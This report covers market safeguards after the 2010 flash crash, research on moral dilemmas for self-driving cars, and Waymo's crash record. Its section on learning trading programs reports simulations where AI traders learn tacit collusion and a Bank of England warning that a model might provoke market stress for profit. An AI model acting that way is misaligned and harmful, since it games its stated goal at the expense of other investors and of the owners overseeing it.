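With a 5% band, for example, nobody could have bought or sold Accenture for less than about $38 when its average price was $40. The price could still have fallen further over several minutes, because the band moves with the recent average, but it could not have fallen to one cent from one trade to the next.

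The pre-trade checks come from the SEC's Market Access Rule, which NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists among the main improvements of the period. These checks protect against a typing error or a broken program better than against an unwise order that the trader intended. CME already had limits on order size in 2010, and CME Group says they worked as designed during the crash.

It is less certain that a pause ends a crash. Prices stopped falling immediately after the five-second halt on 6 May, and both CME and the regulators credit the halt. But Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason, which is that some trades in SPY were reaching the public data feed later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. The delays began at about the same time as the crash. When they reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and prices recovered from that point. Aldrich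 and colleagues called this explanation preliminary, and both events may have helped. A pause that works by giving people time to check their data would help less if the data were still wrong when the pause ended.

### How the safeguards performed

Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, called 24 August 2015 the first true opportunity to judge the reforms. Share prices had fallen around the world. Before trading in shares opened at 9:30 that day, SPY was more than 5% below its last close and the E-mini had fallen by its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

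The price bands then caused 1,278 trading halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. About 80% of all exchange-traded products had no halts.

These funds depend on arbitrage. If a fund costs less than the shares it holds, traders can buy the fund and sell the shares until the two prices match. That morning, nearly half the shares held by the funds started trading late on the New York Stock Exchange, partly because of the exchange's own protections against extreme moves. Traders could not be sure what the funds were worth, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The bands then triggered trading halts in the funds too, making it even harder to bring the prices together.

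This explanation doesn't cover everything, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also had extreme price swings, although all the Nasdaq-listed shares opened on schedule. Novick and colleagues point out that the market functioned for most of the day despite record trading, but they worked for BlackRock, which sells exchange-traded funds and had an interest in defending them. The day showed that safeguards that work for single shares can cause trouble when the value of one security depends on trading in others. The SEC later paid for *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), a study of how the bands affected linked options and futures. The exchanges also changed how they reopened trading after a halt.

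The new rules first triggered market-wide halts in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time share trading stopped for 15 minutes. A working group from the exchanges and the financial industry concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

It is hard to say how much harm the halts prevented, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. Investors were reacting to real news about a pandemic, so a quick return to the earlier price would not have shown that the halts worked. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which the halt began, including 16 March, when it fell about 12%. The halts may still have given investors time to find money and correct mistakes.

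Pre-trade checks blocked only part of a mistaken order on 2 May 2022. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed a figure in the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell in several countries, most sharply in Sweden, where the main index briefly lost about 8%.

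The checks stopped more than half the order, and the trader stopped most of the rest, but the bank still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. Citigroup's software had produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up message, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling past the first few lines. No control rejected the whole order. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024. A fixed limit that the trader could not override would have prevented the failure, most of which had little to do with how advanced the trading program was.

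### Side effects

Circuit breakers can encourage the selling they are meant to prevent, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to halt after a 7% fall may sell at 6%, for fear of not being able to sell later. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a model in which a market-wide halt lowers share prices, makes them more volatile and can make them more likely to reach the trigger. The result is theoretical, but something similar may have happened in China. Regulators there introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days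 of 2016, and the regulators suspended the rule.

In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied the single-share trading pauses that the US introduced after the flash crash. They found that the pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a new price. But afterwards, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

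These side effects are a reason to choose thresholds carefully rather than to abolish halts. They also make the present payoff harder to measure. A count of halts shows how often a rule took effect, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the rule prevented. The loss of about $1 trillion in the 2010 crash is a poor estimate of what was at stake, because share prices recovered. When an investor sold at a very low price, another usually gained what the first lost. The lasting harms were those transfers, the time spent sorting out cancelled trades, and possibly a loss of trust in markets.

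### Who did the work

Officials published their preliminary findings, their full report and an advisory committee's recommendations between May 2010 and February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The committee's eight members included the economists Robert Engle, Maureen O'Hara and Joseph Stiglitz, and former heads of the CFTC and the SEC. The SEC and the exchanges introduced the first trading pauses for individual shares before the committee finished its work.

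AI safety researchers had no visible part in developing these safeguards. The open letter that brought many of these researchers together came almost five years after the 2010 crash, and US exchanges had already adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. AI safety research therefore had close to zero counterfactual effect on the safeguards in the table.

This means that supporters of near-term AI safety research cannot count these reforms among the field's achievements. They would need to show that machine-learning researchers can add something that regulators and financial economists would miss. Market safety may still be a good use of a researcher's time, since someone had to do the work and it probably prevented some harm.

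Access to data is one obstacle. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow individual accounts because they worked for the CFTC, as staff or contractors. Aldrich and colleagues used data that exchanges sell, which showed the orders but not who had sent them. A machine-learning researcher at a university would usually have only the exchange data. Such researchers might have more to offer when a program learns its strategy, because even its owner may not know what the strategy is.

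### Trading programs that learn

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the finance researchers Dou, Goldstein and Ji study this possibility by simulating a market in which several programs have private information about an asset's value. The programs learn how much to trade by Q-learning, a method that estimates how profitable each action is and updates the estimate after each result. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

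Informed traders who compete usually trade a lot, which moves the price towards the asset's true value and reduces their profits. They would earn more as a group if they all traded less. In the simulations, the programs often learned to do this, and Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways it happened.

When there was little random trading, prices showed what the other programs had done. The programs learned to hold back as long as the price suggested the others were doing the same, and to trade aggressively when it suggested one had not. This resembles the threats that keep a human cartel together.

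When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could no longer detect cheating, but they still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive trade earns $60 half the time and loses $40 otherwise, for an average gain of $10, while a cautious trade always earns $5. A program that loses on its first aggressive trade may underestimate the value of such trades and stop making them, so it never gets the data that would correct its estimate. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all become too cautious and earn more together than they would by competing.

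Both results harm other investors, because prices contain less information and it costs more to trade. They are also hard for the law to address. A prosecutor can look for messages between human traders who fix prices, but these programs never made an agreement, and in the second case they do not respond to one another.

The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. It has only a few learning programs, which practise for very many rounds under stable conditions. Real firms change their strategies, compete with many others and would lose money while their programs learned. The experiment shows that such collusion is possible, but not how common it is.

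In its 2025 assessment, the Bank of England raised the related concern that several firms might rely on similar models and sell the same assets at once. It also warned that a model might learn that it makes more money during market stress and act to make stress more likely, without its owner intending this. Such behavior would be specification gaming, with profit as the stated goal.

The safeguards adopted after 2010 would help with some of these problems. A price band blocks a trade at one cent whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model sent the order. Size limits also apply regardless of the sender, so regulators would not need to understand the model to use either safeguard. Collusion of the kind that Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe is harder to catch because it can occur without unusually large orders or sudden price moves, and so without triggering a halt. To detect it, a regulator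 would have to compare actual prices with its estimate of competitive prices, or test the programs before firms use them.

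## Moral dilemmas in self-driving cars

US regulators investigated the 2010 flash crash after it happened, but researchers took up the moral questions about self-driving cars early. By 2015, psychologists were asking people whom a driverless car should kill if it could not save everyone, a trolley-type dilemma. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, notes that this is often the first thing people bring up when they hear about the ethics of autonomous cars. The research was useful only if car makers, legislators or theorists used something that came out of it, and the dilemma's popularity doesn't show that they did.

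### Cars that people praise but would not buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how makers should program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

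The 259 people in the third survey imagined themselves in the car, some of them with a family member. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not, but their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. A similar gap appeared in a fourth survey, in which 267 people divided 100 points among different programs. A program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

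Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma. Everyone wants other people to ride in cars that minimise casualties, but each person is tempted to buy a car that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems with regulation, but the participants disliked that idea too. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

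Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring cars to minimise casualties could lead to more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and that the rule would prevent another 10. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to offset the 1,000 extra deaths.

This argument depends on people doing what they said they would do. Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car in 2015, and the participants did not represent the US population. They also had to picture their own deaths just before answering a question about buying a car, whereas a real buyer would consider price and overall safety too. Robotaxi passengers do not buy the car. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap in buying intentions reflects the very beginning of a public debate and may not last.

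### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then joined a much larger project, the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car was about to crash, and the visitor chose between the outcome of staying on course and the outcome of swerving. A session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of which came from about 26 million possibilities.

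The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the potential victims were human or animal, their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving them required the car to swerve. No visitor could compare all the combinations, so the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor by averaging over all the others. The effect of age was 0.49, which means a young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. Visitors would produce roughly this effect if they saved the young group in 75 of every 100 such dilemmas and the old group in 25.

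Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had only weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course. Nearly 493,000 visitors also reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These characteristics made some preferences slightly stronger or weaker but did not reverse any.

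Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. A broadly Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. A Southern cluster of Latin American countries and places with French influence had unusually strong preferences for saving women and fit people. Respondents in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to save jaywalkers, and those in countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim to know the causes.

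The large sample makes the estimates precise without making them representative. Visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues describe them as probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who would be early users of driverless cars. If those people differ from everyone else, collecting more answers from them would not correct for the difference.

### What a forced choice can show

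Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK how to program cars and randomly gave some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of people without the third option saved the women, while 97.9% of those with it chose equal treatment.

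The third option did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to save people who obeyed the law. In a third study, of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered who they were.

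Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answer in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that wording still mattered. For half of the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the first and second studies. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who used sliders to show how much each factor should matter and could choose equality by setting a slider to the middle. The preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. The most common setting for social status, however, was equality, and the same visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas.

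The sliders may also have influenced visitors' answers, because each one started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the dilemmas they had just answered. Results were similar among visitors who moved a given slider, but they too had seen its starting position. Both methods suggest that people do not want cars to copy the status bias in their own forced choices. The methods gave different results for age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment when it was available.

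These surveys can show how people answer a particular question, and governments can use them to see that a policy may be unpopular. They are poor evidence of what people will do when they can buy or ride in such a car, and they cannot establish what is right. Lundgren (2020) points out in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* that a majority's preference for racist policies would give us no reason to program cars that way.

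The dilemmas also leave out uncertainty. A visitor to the Moral Machine knows who is on the road and that one group will die. Lundgren argues that visitors' answers do not automatically translate into preferences about risks, because people often treat small probabilities differently than a simple calculation would predict. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of these debates, describes survey evidence that people want a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produces the best result. A program built from Moral Machine answers might therefore swerve to save more lives when many people would rather it stayed in its lane and braked.

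### The case against the trolley model

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines a trolley case by four conditions. The car must choose between two actions, it knows what each will cause, each divides benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither satisfies everyone. Critics doubt that cars will often meet these conditions. Keeling describes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection that the conditions tend to conflict. A car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the crash, while one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose whom to hit.

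Roff objects that a car makes a long series of decisions rather than one. She expects most self-driving cars to use something like a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting with incomplete information. The car's sensors don't reveal the full state of the road. A parked van may hide a child, for example. So the program keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It picks an action, such as slowing down slightly, takes new sensor readings, updates the belief and picks again. A policy is a rule that maps beliefs to actions, and engineers look for one that earns the most reward over the whole sequence.

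On this model, the important decision about the hidden child comes several seconds before a collision, when the program chooses how fast to pass the van. By the time the case looks like a trolley dilemma, the most useful options are gone. Roff adds that a program could learn what to do in a dilemma only if engineers trained it on many examples labeled with the right answer, so the mathematics can't settle a disagreement about what that answer is.

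Basl and Behrends argue in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that training cars on moral dilemmas could cause more deaths overall, even if everyone agrees on the right answers. Engineers who use machine learning can't decide on a car's behaviour one situation at a time, because the same training affects everything the car does. Suppose a developer adds thousands of unavoidable crashes to the training data. Over some period, the cars save two more lives in such crashes, but they become slightly worse at ordinary driving, and five more people die in ordinary driving as a result. A developer who wants to save as many lives as possible should then leave the dilemmas out, even if a car without that training sometimes hits five people when it could have hit one.

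A moral principle can be correct even when what it implies in a trolley case is a bad instruction for a car. Basl and Behrends want engineers to apply a principle to the design of the whole system, including the choice of training data. They do not reject ethics or thought experiments.

Other critics would rather study different problems. De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, whom Keeling quotes, argue that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas are very unlikely to help cars do this better. A later paper by De Freitas and colleagues proposes "commonsense tests" instead. Examiners assume that a person who passes a driving test also has the common sense to handle a fallen branch or a police officer's hand signals, but they can't assume this about a machine. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, recommends studying mundane situations, such as approaching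 a pedestrian crossing, because cars face them constantly. He also thinks these situations call for a political answer, because how long pedestrians wait and how fast traffic moves affect everyone in a city. He wants the city's residents to settle such questions by balancing their interests.

### The defence

Most supporters of trolley cases do not expect them to happen often. According to Roff, the philosopher Patrick Lin uses them to isolate assumptions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting someone die. He also notes that programmers, unlike human drivers, have time to think about a crash in advance and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome.

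Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law. The law assumes that gas particles take up no space, which is not true of any real gas, but it still describes how pressure, volume and temperature affect one another in many real gases. In the same way, an unrealistic dilemma might reveal which features of an action make it right or wrong.

Keeling tests the claim that only the amount of harm matters with a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, he will die but the crowd will be safe. A car that only minimised harm would have to kill him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters. If Keeling is right, a developer who tells engineers only to minimise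 harm has given them the wrong goal.

Keeling answers the objection about uncertainty with the usual model of decisions under risk. For each action *a*, a program adds up the value of every possible outcome, weighted by its probability:

Expected value of *a* = Σ (probability of each state of the world × value of what *a* causes in that state)

Trolley cases don't show how likely each outcome of a self-driving car's action is, but Keeling thinks they help determine how good or bad each outcome would be. The car's program requires those values whether or not the outcome is certain.

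Lundgren thinks this reasoning is too hasty. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though other considerations can override it. On that view, putting someone at risk needs its own justification, which a weighted sum of outcomes could leave out. Keeling defines outcomes broadly, so he could include the exposure itself among them. But he could not work out how much weight to give it from a trolley case in which it is certain who will live and who will die.

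Keeling's argument is convincing as a defence of trolley cases in moral theory. It gives much less support to the Moral Machine, because a philosopher uses a case to test a principle and can reject a common reaction as a prejudice, while a survey only counts reactions. The argument also does not answer Basl and Behrends, who already accept that people can learn a principle from a case. Someone still has to work out what the principle implies for a car's speed, training and following distance.

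Philosophers also disagree about which principle the cases support. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He argues that this follows even if it is right to divert the trolley and kill one person instead of five. An engineer could program this rule more easily than a ranking of victims, but it conflicts with the view of most people in the surveys that the car should save more lives.

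### Dividing risk in ordinary driving

Russell and colleagues ask how a self-driving car should weigh a possible injury against material damage. Suppose a car can either scrape a parked van, with a 95% chance of causing $20,000 of damage, or steer around it, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian. The expected damage to the van is $19,000, so a program that compares expected costs will scrape the van only if it values preventing the injury at more than $190 million. If the chance of injury were 1 in 100, the threshold would be $1.9 million. Whatever the car does implies a price on the injury, though developers may dislike setting one.

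The same calculation can divide risk between people. Expected harm is the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. If a death counts as one million units, a one-in-a-million chance of death is one unit of expected harm. A car overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road has two options. In option A, it stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. In option B, it moves out towards oncoming traffic, which gives the cyclist more room but puts the car's passenger in more danger.

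| Option | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass close to the cyclist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B: move out towards oncoming traffic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A program that minimises total expected harm picks A, while one that protects the worst-off person picks B. Over ten million such manoeuvres, A would kill about eight cyclists and one passenger, and B would kill about five of each. B therefore divides the risk more equally but kills one more person. One argument for B is that the passenger chose to ride in a car, which endangers others far more than a bicycle does, while an argument for A is that the extra person who dies under B also has a claim to protection.

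A developer could combine the two rules by giving a weight *w* to the worst-off person and 1 − *w* to the total. A then scores 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w*, or 0.9 − 0.1*w*, and B scores 1.0(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, or 1.0 − 0.5*w*. The program picks the option with the lower score, which is A when *w* is below 0.25 and B when it is above. A small change to *w* could move the danger from cyclists to passengers wherever the cars drive, and a person watching a single car would not notice.

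Expected harm also leaves out some differences people may care about. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, compare a one-in-two chance that one person dies with a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first has fewer expected deaths, 0.5 against about 0.67, but the second gives a better chance that nobody dies. They point out that even a utilitarian, who wants the best overall consequences, need not rank options by expected deaths.

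Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to divide such risks. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and moved it left or right with a slider. The chance of a collision was very small but grew as the car got closer to either one, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision.

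On average, participants moved the self-driving car from the middle towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, and they moved it further when the difference in numbers was greater. The shift was modest. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, with the middle at about 50, the fitted trend puts the car at a distance of about 61 from a vehicle with five people when the other had one. When participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, the distance was about 58, so they accepted a slightly higher risk to themselves to protect others. The trends in the two conditions did not differ significantly. In a follow-up study, 99 of 108 participants correctly said that the middle was the safest place for the self-driving car, so most had probably understood that moving it away from the middle made it less safe.

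This seems to contradict Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that people want a car that protects them. People may accept a tiny extra risk but not certain death. The studies also differed in country and date, and Krügel and Uhl asked where a car should drive rather than which car to buy. But if the size of the risk explains the different results, the social dilemma may be much less serious in everyday traffic than in trolley cases.

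*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues, presents software that compares possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates the risk each path would impose on each road user. It combines five principles: reduce the total risk, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and keep every risk below an acceptable maximum. The researchers examined the effects of these principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and published the code.

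The planner shows that engineers can write several moral principles into one program that also handles ordinary driving. In simulation, though, the program gets accurate information about where everyone is. A real car has to estimate the chance and severity of a crash from imperfect sensor data, and a mistake in those estimates could matter more than the choice between two principles. Developers also can't learn from the simulations how much weight each principle deserves.

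### What reached the law and the companies

Germany went furthest in turning trolley-type dilemmas into official rules, with a code published in 2017 by its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. According to Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, the code begins with safety and says that authorities should license automated systems only if they promise to reduce harm. On dilemmas, Awad and colleagues report that Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animal life. They report that Rule 9 forbids distinctions by personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The code also forbids sacrificing people who played no part in creating a traffic risk to save those who did.

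Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is the clearest case in which discussion of moral dilemmas led to rules that manufacturers must follow. It amended the Road Traffic Act to require that a driverless car's accident-avoidance system be able to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

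The surveys contributed little to Germany's rule against ranking lives by age. The commission finished its work a year before Awad and colleagues published their results, and it rejected one of the strongest preferences they later found, for saving the young. Germany had already dealt with a similar question in 2006, when its Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. The country might well have adopted the rule without any research on self-driving cars, so that research probably had little effect on it. The surveys do help governments predict complaints. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma, and a government that forbids distinctions by age would have to explain why.

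A ban on ranking lives is also fairly easy to follow. Bigman and Gray note that a car can treat people equally by not detecting their age, sex or social class. A rule that protected children first would be much harder to follow, since the car would have to recognise a child correctly in the moment before a crash. Lundgren likewise says that Lin's example of a choice between an eight-year-old girl and an eighty-year-old grandmother assumes abilities that cars did not have in 2020.

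Expert advice in the European Union moved from dilemmas to everyday risk. The European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* in 2020. Two of its recommendations, as Krügel and Uhl summarise them, are that cars should adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users and that developers should consider how driving continuously distributes risk. Manufacturers do not have to follow the report, but it raises the question in the cyclist example. The German ban on personal distinctions does not answer that question, because neither option depends on who the cyclist is.

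Krügel and Uhl describe patents by Google and later Waymo, its former self-driving car project, for a program that compares the risks of different actions. For each action, the program multiplies the size of each risk, including risks to other road users, by its probability and adds the results. Another Google patent describes a car that shifts within its lane, either to get further from a large truck or to give vulnerable people more room. These two purposes could conflict, as they do in the cyclist example. The patents do not specify who decides how bad each outcome is, and a company may patent a method that its cars never use.

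Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology, took a different approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They proposed precise rules for avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault. One rule sets a minimum following distance. As a simplified example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The car behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it travels 20 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking. If the car in front brakes twice as hard, it stops in 25 metres, so the gap between them must be at least 45 metres.

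Engineers can check this rule, and following it prevents some situations in which a car would have to choose a victim. Setting the rule still involves moral choices. A longer gap is safer but slows traffic, and somebody has to decide how hard the car in front might brake. The Mobileye rules do not rank possible victims and are not based on surveys about whom to sacrifice. The crash record of a company's cars is better evidence of whether its rules protect people than its patents or papers are.

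### Combining people's values

The dilemma research may have been more useful to theorists who study how to combine many people's values into one decision. The Moral Machine gave them an unusually large set of people's answers to the same kind of question. Basl and Behrends cite a 2017 proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues to use the data in a voting system for cars. The system would estimate each person's preferences from their past choices, predict how they would vote in a new dilemma, and combine the predicted votes.

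*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the data to test methods of collective choice, with 137 countries as voters. It represents each outcome of a dilemma as a list of 24 numbers, *f*, and each country's preferences as a list of weights, *u*. A country prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b* if *u* · (*f*ₐ − *f*ᵦ) is positive, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

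Suppose, for example, that each outcome is described by two numbers, how many people survive and how many of them are children. Outcome *a* saves three adults, which is (3, 0), and outcome *b* saves two children, which is (2, 2), so *a* minus *b* is (1, −2). A country with weights (1, 0.3) scores this difference as 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and prefers to save the adults. If its weight on children were 0.8 instead, the score would be 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and it would prefer to save the children.

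The paper then generates 100 random policies for the countries to vote on. In one version, a country approves a policy if they agree on more than half of the dilemmas, from a random set of 10,000, on which the country has a strong opinion. In another, approval depends directly on how well the policy matches the country's weights. The paper runs 60 such elections. Because the policies are random, the elections test voting methods and cannot show what a car maker should program.

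The choice of method matters for much the same reason as in the cyclist example. Suppose three countries rate policy X at 10, 0 and 0 and policy Y at 3, 3 and 3. X wins by 10 to 9 if the ratings are added up, but Y wins by three approvals to one if each country approves any policy it rates at 2 or more. Survey data cannot settle which method is fairer, and someone also has to decide who gets a vote. Among the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, so one vote per country would give some people's answers thousands of times more influence than others'.

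*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Moral Machine to evaluate language models by having them judge 10,000 generated dilemmas. It calculates the effect of each of the nine factors on a model's choices, then measures the distance between those nine numbers and the averages for the human visitors. A smaller distance counts as closer alignment with human preferences.

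This gives researchers a simple way to compare models, but it treats the visitors' average forced choice as the right answer. Suppose two models match the visitors on all eight factors other than status, but one favours high-status people as much as the visitors did and the other ignores status. The first would score better, even though the visitors most often set the status slider to equal treatment.

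## What the crash records of self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars have covered enough miles with nobody at the wheel for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo has the largest public record. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo has more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities.

The crash data come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while a car's automation is running or within 30 seconds after it stops. The order does not require them to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so the best comparisons all concern Waymo.

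### Waymo against human drivers

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo did the research itself and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. The researchers divided the number of Waymo cars in crashes of a given severity by the miles driven, regardless of who was at fault. They compared this rate with one for human drivers in the same places, based on police-reported crashes and estimated mileage. Of eleven crash types, collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest total reduction, and no type was significantly more common than among human drivers. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes per mile that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

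Waymo has since extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Over that distance, these rates amount to about 182 crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures imply about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of the US car insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read descriptions of the crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Across all companies, with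 or without a safety driver, they answered yes or maybe for only 159 of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159.

| Waymo miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| 56.7 million | The same, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76–98% |
| 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | About 79–85% |
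| 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | About 85–99% |
| 50 million (IIHS) | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| 50 million (IIHS) | Injury crashes | 81% | 68–89% |

The two approximate intervals follow from the crash counts if crashes occur independently. None of the intervals accounts for error in the human benchmark.

### How fair the comparison is

NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

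Location makes a bigger difference. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile. This gives human drivers in San Francisco 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues got 1.27 using the average for the whole urban area. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only part of that gap. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in San Francisco is 90% by its own method and 76% by theirs, and the true figure depends on how well Waymo's weighting reflects the streets its cars use.

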